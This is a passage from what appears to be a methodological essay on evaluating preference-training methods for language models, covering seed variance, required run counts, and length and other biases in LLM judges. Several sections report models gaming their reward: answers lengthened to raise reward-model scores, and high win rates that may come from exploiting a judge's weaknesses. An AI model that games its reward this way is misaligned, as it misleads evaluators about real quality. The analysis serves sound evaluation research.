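To pass the test, a variant had to lead DPO by at least 6.2 points across the five runs, so one that truly beat DPO by 4 points would usually have failed. A variant with a true gain of 2 points could have passed only if its measured gain was, by chance, more than three times as large.

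A non-significant difference therefore doesn't show that two methods are equal. The Hinge variant scored almost the same as DPO, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.3 to +3.5 points. ORPO's interval runs from 1.3 to 6.9 points, or from roughly −2 to +10 if widened to account for 19 comparisons. To show that two methods are equal to within a point, the whole interval would have to lie between −1 and +1, which would take at least 40 runs of each.

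Li concludes that changing the loss function makes a difference of about 1 point and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO. The data support only a weaker claim, that none of the variants is likely to be 8 or more points better than DPO in this setting. Several could still be 3 or 4 points better. The loss function also made a large difference in these configurations, since ORPO and SimPO are 15.7 points apart.

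### Seeds that changed nothing

Partway through the project, Li discovered that runs with different seeds had been identical. The training examples were shuffled by DistributedSampler, a component of the neural-network library PyTorch. It uses seed 0 unless the user's program supplies another, and Li's program didn't. Every run also started from the same pretrained weights, so changing the seed had no effect. In the main comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

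Li fixed the bug and trained five methods again at that size, with three seeds each:

| Method | Accuracy before the fix | Three runs after the fix | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.66 | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 54.36 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 52.24 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 51.15 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 49.08 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 38.67 |

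The order stayed the same, but the old results for DPO and SimPO were higher than any of their three new results. The single-run result was too high by about 2 points for DPO and nearly 5 for SimPO.

The new runs also weaken the claim that no variant beats DPO. IPO's worst run is 2.4 points better than DPO's best, and Welch's test gives a p of about 0.01 for the difference in means, which is still above the corrected threshold. But IPO scored 2.6 points higher than DPO in the twenty-way comparison and 3.2 points higher here, so it may well be slightly better on this task.

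The bug's effect on the twenty-way comparison is unclear. Li reports that for 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs ended with identical losses, as the bug would cause. But the published accuracies vary by at least 0.6 points for every method, and identical models that always choose the most likely word should get identical scores. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The means are probably about right, because when Li retrained four of the methods, their means changed by less than 0.7 points. The p-values are less trustworthy, because they depend on spreads that may not come from training.

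There were no new runs at 7 billion parameters. Several results at that size have a printed standard deviation of 0.0 because they summarize copies of one run. A spread of exactly zero is reason for suspicion. Researchers can catch this kind of bug early by checking that two seeds give different training losses.

### SimPO at β = 0.1

SimPO's deficit of 11.5 points is far too large to be due to chance, but its configuration may have caused it. Li ran SimPO with β = 0.1, the value used for DPO, and γ = 0.5. Meng and colleagues had chosen β values of 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO. Ahrabian and colleagues searched β values from 1.0 upward, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 20 worked best on mathematics.

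Meng and colleagues used target gaps (γ/β) between 0.12 and 0.80. The gap here is 5, so a typical token of the winning answer would have to become about 150 times as probable as a typical token of the losing one.

A model is unlikely to reach that target, so the push from training weakens very little. The push on each pair is proportional to σ(γ − β × gap), where the gap is the winner's average log-probability minus the loser's. With β = 2 and γ = 1, this factor falls from 0.73 at a gap of 0 to 0.05 at a gap of 2. With Li's values, it falls only from 0.62 to 0.57. Training therefore pushes almost as hard on pairs the model already ranks correctly as on pairs it gets wrong, and SimPO has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. The small β also makes every push weaker, but the optimizer, AdamW, scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels that effect.

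The same β and γ did well at 7 billion parameters, so they can't be harmful at every size, which counts against this explanation. A SimPO run on the smaller model took 14 minutes on one GPU, so a few runs with β = 2 would do much to settle the question. Until someone does them, the result shows only that SimPO is worse than DPO at β = 0.1 on this model. Running more seeds makes the mean more precise but can't correct a badly chosen configuration.

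### Rankings that change with model size and task

Li also compared the methods at four model sizes. The strict score requires the answer in the expected format, while the flexible score accepts it in other forms. All figures are GSM8K accuracies, scored strictly unless marked otherwise.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained chat model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
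| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO goes from last at 1.5B to first at 7B, but its 7B lead over DPO is only 2 points and comes from one run of each. The limited number of test problems alone gives that difference a standard error of about 1.4 points if the errors are independent. Under flexible scoring, DPO is first and SimPO is fourth of the five methods. SimPO's large deficit does shrink at 7B, but its first place depends on the scoring method.

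Supervised fine-tuning provides better evidence of a reversal. It is first at 1.5B and last at 7B under both ways of scoring.

Those columns differ in training method as well as model size. Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but used LoRA at 7B, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small additions to them. To separate the effects of size and method, Li also tried LoRA at 3B and found little difference from full training. That is a weak test, because the 3B scores mostly reflect formatting. The untrained 3B model scored 62.9% under flexible scoring and 10.7% under strict scoring.

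An average over the four sizes would hide this. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO have similar averages, 45.8% and 45.3%, but fine-tuning is 5.3 points better at 1.5B and 7.4 points worse at 7B. Anyone choosing a method for a particular model would do better to look at the result for the nearest size.

The gaps between methods also depend on the task. At 1.5B, the best of five methods on GSM8K was a version of GRPO at 58.0%, 19.3 points above the worst, SimPO, at 38.7%. On MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems, the same five models scored within 0.54 points of one another. The standard error of a single MATH score is about 0.6 points, so the ranking is uninformative, although the paper describes it as another reversal. Averaging the two benchmarks would give the GRPO model a 9.6-point lead over SimPO, which is half its lead on GSM8K and far larger than any gap on MATH.

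All the models were trained on GSM8K problems, and the small spread on MATH may only mean that this training didn't carry over. The paper gives no MATH score for the untrained model, so the spread doesn't show that the methods are equally good at teaching difficult mathematics. On three tests of general reasoning, every trained model's average was within 0.3 points of the untrained model's.

Averages over tasks can hide differences between seeds as well. *CaveBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, reports two SimPO runs that both scored 57.2% overall but differed by 2 points on sequences of four events. Two runs of KTO, another preference method, differed by 2.5 points overall and 6.5 points on the four-event sequences.

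### How many runs a small gain needs

The number of runs needed follows from the standard error. If each method has n runs with standard deviation σ, the difference between the two means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. It will do so 80% of the time if the true difference Δ is 0.84 standard errors above that line, which means Δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n). Solving for n gives

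n = 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

Halving the gain therefore quadruples the number of runs. Verma (2026) applies this formula in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* with a standard deviation of 5 points, the figure the book gives for its own runs. The table compares the result with those for two smaller standard deviations, one from Li's DPO runs and one from a fine-tuning study discussed below.

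| Standard deviation between runs | 5-point gain | 3-point gain | 2-point gain | 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 (Verma) | 16 | 44 | 99 | 393 |
| 4.4 (fine-tuning in Greek) | 13 | 34 | 76 | 304 |
| 2.27 (Li's DPO) | 4 | 9 | 21 | 81 |

These figures are runs per method, so comparing two methods takes twice as many. The formula treats the standard deviation as known, so a method needs one or two more runs when the formula gives fewer than about ten. Li's corrected threshold would nearly double every figure.

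Verma points out that σ has to be the standard deviation between complete training runs, not the fluctuation between checkpoints of a single run or the error from a limited number of test questions. Reducing σ can take less compute than adding runs. In one of the book's experiments, storing the model's weights in a 4-bit format cut σ to about a third of its previous value and the required runs from 56 to about 7.

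Other studies found much less variation. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds for DPO and a variant of it. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared GRPO with VEPO on the same three seeds, and at 1.5 billion parameters VEPO led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. The standard deviations were only 0.4 to 0.6 points, partly because each score averaged 32 answers per problem over six benchmarks. Three seeds were therefore enough to make a 2-point gain convincing in that setting, whereas a standard deviation of 5 points would have required 99 seeds.

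So no single number of seeds is right for every study, and researchers have to estimate σ for their own training. A few runs give a poor estimate. The standard deviation is 2.27 points across Li's five DPO runs in the twenty-way comparison, but 0.75 across the three runs after the bug fix. (Li reports 0.61, dividing by the number of runs instead of one less.) Detecting a 2-point gain would take 21 runs if the first figure is right and only 3 if the second is. After three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be six times the measured one.

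Compute would not have been much of an obstacle for Li. The 100 runs took about 30 GPU-hours, so 21 new runs each of ORPO and DPO would take about 13. Because this would be a single planned comparison on new seeds, it would need no correction for the other 18 variants. It could detect a gain half the size of the one Li measured. At 7 billion parameters, where one run took about 6 GPU-hours, the same test would take around 250 GPU-hours.

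### Evaluation noise and training noise

A seed can also control how a finished model samples its answers. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured this evaluation noise by testing nine existing models 20 times each on mathematics problems, changing only the evaluation seed.

Hochlehnert and colleagues report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, though the largest in their main results table is 9. The noise was worst on AIME'24, a competition with only 30 problems, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.7% there with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, compared with 0.3 points on a 500-problem test. They recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for small benchmarks. When they retested models that others had trained from the distilled model with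 reinforcement learning, most of the published gains were within the noise. Only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the benchmarks.

Averaging over ten evaluation seeds would reduce the 4.8 points to 1.5. It wouldn't reduce the uncertainty from having only 30 problems, and it couldn't show what a second training run would produce, because each of the nine models came from a single run.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, instead measured the noise from training alone. They fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the training seed, and tested each version on the same questions with no randomness in how it generated answers. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The differences they had previously been interpreting between datasets and training recipes were all smaller than the 7.7-point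 range across these runs, which differed only in seed. This was supervised fine-tuning, so the variation in preference training may be larger or smaller.

Those three scores look more like two typical runs and one failure than ordinary scatter. The formula for n assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed, so it is a poor guide if a method occasionally fails badly. In that case, a user would learn more from the share of failed runs than from the mean.

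Analysing results prompt by prompt doesn't remove the need for repeat runs. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds. On a commonsense test called COPA, average accuracy was 73%, but pairs of runs gave the same answer to only 68% of the questions. A paired comparison can show that one trained model beats another on the tested prompts, but another run of the same recipe would win on a different subset of them.

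Training randomness and the choice of prompts both add noise to a win rate. Suppose training adds a standard deviation of 2 points and the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 add 1.8. A win rate from one run then has a standard error of √(2² + 1.8²), or 2.7 points. Averaging five runs lowers it to 2.0, but getting below 1.8 requires more prompts.

### Repeated runs that measure win rates

Papers on preference alignment often report only the error due to the choice of prompts, as Meng and colleagues and Viano and colleagues did. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (2026) even cites the standard errors from AlpacaEval 2's software as evidence that its results are robust.

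Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using four seeds and the same learning rate for each size. They measured win rates by having GPT-3.5 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. They kept the failed runs for analysis, which gives a fairer picture of PPO than the best run would.

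*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used repeated runs to compare random selection of answer pairs with active selection, which looks for the most informative pairs, in a version of DPO that collects new preferences during training. Active selection showed no consistent advantage in win rate against the starting model, and it took about 20 times as long per training step.

The seeds mattered more for the models' general abilities. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless with randomly chosen pairs and a safety model as the judge, its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9. Some runs collapsed while others were nearly unharmed, so the average isn't typical of either group. With actively selected pairs, the average change was 0.1 points and the standard deviation 0.4. Such a collapse could go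 unnoticed if only win rates were reported. With a weaker judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons after losing over 10 points of general accuracy.

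## Answer length and the judge's preferences

Running more seeds can show that a gain wasn't luck, but not that the winning answers are better. If a judge favours long answers, a method that lengthens answers will tend to score higher with every seed, on every task and from every starting model. This preference for length is the best-studied bias of its kind, and AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate is an attempt to remove it.

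### How preference training lengthens answers

In many preference datasets, the longer of two answers wins slightly more than half the time, perhaps because it contains more information. A reward model can learn this tendency and exaggerate it. Reinforcement learning then raises the reward partly by making answers longer. DPO can also make answers longer because its loss sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer, so long answers produce larger updates, as Meng and colleagues point out.

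If the judge also favours length, the extra text raises the win rate. Dubois and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 against its own ordinary answers. Its raw win rate was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. A training method that had only the same effect as the request for detail would have gained 14 points over the 50% baseline without teaching the model anything.

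### How much of the reward gain came from length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of PPO's benefit came from length. The experiments started from fine-tuned versions of Llama 7B and used three datasets: WebGPT (general questions with human preferences), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as preferences) and RLCD (dialogues with automatically generated preferences). Always picking the longer answer would match 56%, 60% and 63% of the labels. The reward models relied on length much more than these percentages suggest. Across eight answers to the same prompt, their scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on average.

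To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bucket. Suppose short answers earn an average reward of 0 before training and 0.1 after, while long ones earn 1.0 before and 1.1 after. If the share of long answers rises from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Only 0.1 of that 0.7 gain, or 14%, would remain if the mix of lengths hadn't changed.

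| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per answer, before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same share with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |
| Win rate against starting model, standard PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

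The 2% estimate for WebGPT is unreliable because few answers had similar lengths before and after standard PPO. With the stronger penalty, answers grew only to 120 tokens, so the 15% estimate is probably more reliable. Either way, most of the reward gain on WebGPT and RLCD came from longer answers.

The length-only reward was highest when an answer reached a target length of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. Training on it produced win rates within 2 points of standard PPO's, a difference too small to detect with 500 prompts. The judge, a simulated panel of language models, may itself have favoured longer answers.

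Still, extra length doesn't fully explain these wins. On WebGPT, the model trained only for length won 56% of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and led to more descriptive answers. On Stack, they trained a reward model on pairs balanced by length. The resulting PPO model's answers averaged only 148 tokens and beat the standard PPO model's 57% of the time, so PPO can improve answers without lengthening them.

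### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues ask what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

probability of a win = σ( a + φ × tanh(d/s) + c × γ )

The first term, a, is the model's general advantage over the opponent. In the second term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the opponent's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. Because tanh levels off, the first standard deviation of extra length adds 0.76 × φ and the next adds only 0.20 × φ. In the third term, γ is the prompt's difficulty for the opponent, and c is how strongly the model's results depend on that difficulty.

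First, a regression across all the models on the leaderboard estimates γ for each prompt. A separate regression for each model then holds γ fixed and estimates a, φ and c, so adding a new model doesn't change the older scores. Finally, setting the length difference d to zero on every prompt removes the second term. The length-controlled win rate is 100 times the average of σ(a + c × γ) over the prompts.

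For a prompt with γ = 0 and a model with a = −0.5 and φ = 1, the formula predicts a 57% chance of winning if the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, and a 38% chance if the answers are equally long.

The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate through length. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the two instructions. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where 1 would mean an identical order, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. With a p-value of 0.07, that increase is suggestive but not conclusive.

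The length correction can be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for strong answers about as long as the opponent's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction attributed the losses to length and raised it to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ, now part of the method, reduced this to 12.2%.

### Two methods that change places

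Meng and colleagues' results for Mistral-Instruct include a reversal between DPO and its variant CPO:

| Measure | DPO | CPO | CPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 24.9 | 28.8 | +3.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.8 | 23.8 | −3.0 |
| Arena-Hard, no length correction | 16.3 | 22.6 | +6.3 |

Both AlpacaEval 2 rows use the same answers and the same verdicts, so the 6.9-point swing comes entirely from the length correction. CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, and Meng and colleagues suggest that this may have raised CPO's Arena-Hard score. A paper that reported only the uncorrected results could have cited two benchmarks to present CPO as an improvement on DPO.

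Most of SimPO's lead over DPO remains after correcting for answer length. Its mean gain across the four starting models falls from 6.4 points to 5.0, so length explains about a fifth of it. SimPO wrote longer answers than DPO in three settings, and the correction reduced its gain in all three. In the fourth, Llama-3-Instruct, it wrote shorter answers, and the correction raised its gain from 2.6 points to 4.4.

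Meng and colleagues also argue that SimPO barely exploits length, because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. On Mistral-Instruct, however, the length-controlled rate is lower, at 32.1% against 34.8%. The argument would be weak even without this exception, because a higher length-controlled rate may only mean that SimPO's answers are shorter than those of its opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, so the comparison with DPO is better evidence.

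### What the correction cannot do

The regression can't distinguish padding from useful detail. If a model starts adding worked examples that readers want, its answers become longer and better, and the correction may remove part of a real improvement. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the user wants to compare the models at equal length. The estimate is also less reliable for a model whose answers are almost always longer than the opponent's, because few verdicts compare answers of equal length.

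Controlling for length leaves the judge's other preferences in place, such as for lists or its own writing style. Dubois and colleagues note that researchers could add a term for each suspected bias. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the official set-up of Arena-Hard v2.0 now uses style control, which extends the same idea to formatting. But for each new term, researchers must decide whether readers want the feature it controls for, and they can't add a term for a bias they haven't noticed.

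Recent papers still differ in what they report. *MixDPO* (2026) gives both raw and length-controlled win rates against its fine-tuned starting model. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) gives raw win rates and tells the judge not to prefer an answer just because it is longer. That instruction may help, but the win rate alone doesn't show how well the judge followed it.

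### Changing the judge

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models judge 4,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers that users had already voted on. The answers came from nine chat models, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. Han and Kim ranked the nine models by each judge's verdicts and by the users' votes, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

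| Judge | τ with human ranking | Model pairs in the opposite order, of 36 | Same verdict in both answer orders | Significant conclusions that match the human one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 83.0% | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 85.8% | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 89.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 87.6% | 17 of 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 78.5% | 7 of 14 |

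The last column covers the 23 model pairs for which the human votes had a statistically significant winner. GPT-6 Luna's judgments had a significant winner for 14 of these pairs, and that winner matched the human one about half the time. The model ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain the poor result.

The larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku did, so a stronger judge isn't automatically closer to what users prefer. Lower agreement doesn't make the larger models worse judges, because casual voters can reward a pleasant presentation over a correct answer.

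Each judge also favored some companies' models over others. Compared with human voters, Opus 5.5 scored Anthropic's models 10 points higher and Alibaba's 19 points lower. Haiku 4.5, also from Anthropic, scored Anthropic's models 10 points lower. When two preference methods start from the same model, this bias should affect both and largely cancel in the difference between their win rates, but a length bias won't cancel if one method produces longer answers than the other.

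Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, compared the effect of changing the judge with that of rerunning the same judge. Four judges evaluated ten models' answers to AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, ten times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts between runs, but no model switched between beating the opponent and losing to it. Changing the judge had a much larger effect. On Arena-Hard, τ between Gemini and two Claude Sonnet judges was 0.42 to 0.64, so 8 to 13 of the 45 model pairs changed order. A length limit cut off some Arena-Hard answers, and Ayyagari warns that the τ values are sensitive to this. Of 15 orderings that Ayyagari expected from the models' reputations, 12 held in every run with Gemini but only 8 held with every judge.

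### Changing the order of answers or the opponent

In Han and Kim's study, swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict on 11% to 22% of pairs. Researchers can keep answer order from favouring either model by judging each pair in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as ties. But a consistent judge doesn't necessarily agree with people. Opus 5.5 was the most consistent of the five judges, yet its verdicts were only moderately close to the voters'.

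*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a stricter version, which counts a win only if two judges both favour the same model in both orders. All other results are ties, worth half a win. This makes doubtful wins less likely to count, but it also pulls the win rate toward 50%. If a model wins 60 comparisons and loses 40, and a third of each become ties, its win rate falls from 60% to 56.7%. Readers therefore can't compare this figure directly with an ordinary win rate.

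The opponent can also change the ranking. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, used each of 22 models in turn as the opponent on Arena-Hard v2.0, with five judges. The τ with the Chatbot Arena ranking differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst opponents, depending on the judge. It differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judges when every model faced every other. They conclude that the opponent matters about as much as the judge. This somewhat exaggerates the opponent's importance, because the gap between best and worst tends to be wider among 22 options than among five.

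Very strong and very weak opponents gave the least reliable rankings. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts don't show which of the others is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a mid-strength opponent for a leaderboard and, for a new training method, a direct comparison with the existing method it resembles. A direct comparison needs no outside opponent, but a judge that favours length will still favour whichever method produces longer answers.

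### Why averaging over tasks does not help

Suppose the measured gain on each task has three parts:

measured gain = true gain + judge's bias + random error

Averaging over tasks reduces random error, because positive and negative errors partly cancel, but it doesn't reduce a bias that has the same sign on every task. Suppose a method makes answers longer without improving them, and the extra length adds 4 points to its win rate on each of four tasks. If the random errors are independent, with a standard error of 2 points on each task, the average gain is still about 4 points, but its standard error is only 1 point. The gain therefore rises from two standard errors on one task to four on average, which makes a false improvement look more convincing.

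The same applies to averages over starting models, configurations and seeds. Averaging over judges can help if their biases differ. Najafi and Fyshe averaged over judges from two companies in the MMPO study. If both judges favour length, though, the bias remains.

### Checks that can expose a shared bias

A second judge from another model family is an easy first check, since disagreement between the two is a useful warning. In Han and Kim's study, GPT-6 Luna's conclusions matched the human ones in 7 of 14 cases. When they kept only the conclusions that Haiku also reached, 7 of 8 were right, but 15 of the 23 comparisons no longer had a conclusion. Combining Haiku with Flash-Lite brought no improvement because both were wrong about the same model pair, so agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it seems.

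The second judge should also be independent of the model that labelled the training data. Oh and colleagues got win rates above 90% by training and testing with DeBERTa, a small and relatively weak judge. For one of the same starting models, training and testing with Skywork, a stronger reward model, gave win rates of only 50% to 60%. A very high win rate under the judge used in training may mean that the model has learned to exploit that judge's weaknesses.

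Human checks on a sample test the judge more directly. Collecting more verdicts from a biased judge doesn't help. Of the 23 model pairs with a clear human preference, Opus 5.5 failed to reproduce the human result reliably on 8, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Haiku needed only 25 verdicts per pair to reproduce it reliably on 22. Han and Kim therefore recommend using a small set of human labels to find out which judge suits the task.

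To test the judge for length bias, researchers could ask people to compare 200 randomly chosen pairs of answers from the two methods, with the methods unnamed. If people choose the longer answer 60% of the time and the judge chooses it 70% of the time, the gap is nearly three standard errors of the human figure. People can also favour length for poor reasons. AlpacaEval's developers originally left length uncorrected because they had found similar biases in human raters. Asking raters to check facts or completeness would give better evidence than asking only which answer they like.

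Scores on tasks with verifiable answers don't depend on a judge's preferences. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, preference training raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-Instruct by 14 points with DPO and 19 with SimPO, but its accuracy on the mathematics problems in GSM8K fell from 68.7% to 49.8% with DPO and 50.7% with SimPO. Both methods also lowered the accuracy of the other three starting models, though the drop for Mistral-Instruct with DPO was negligible.

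Meng and colleagues suggest that the training data, the hyperparameters or a mismatched prompt format in the test may have caused the lower mathematics scores, so the model may have lost less mathematical ability than the scores imply. A mathematics test cannot measure whether an email is well written, but it can show that a model preferred by the judge has become less reliable at something users may need.
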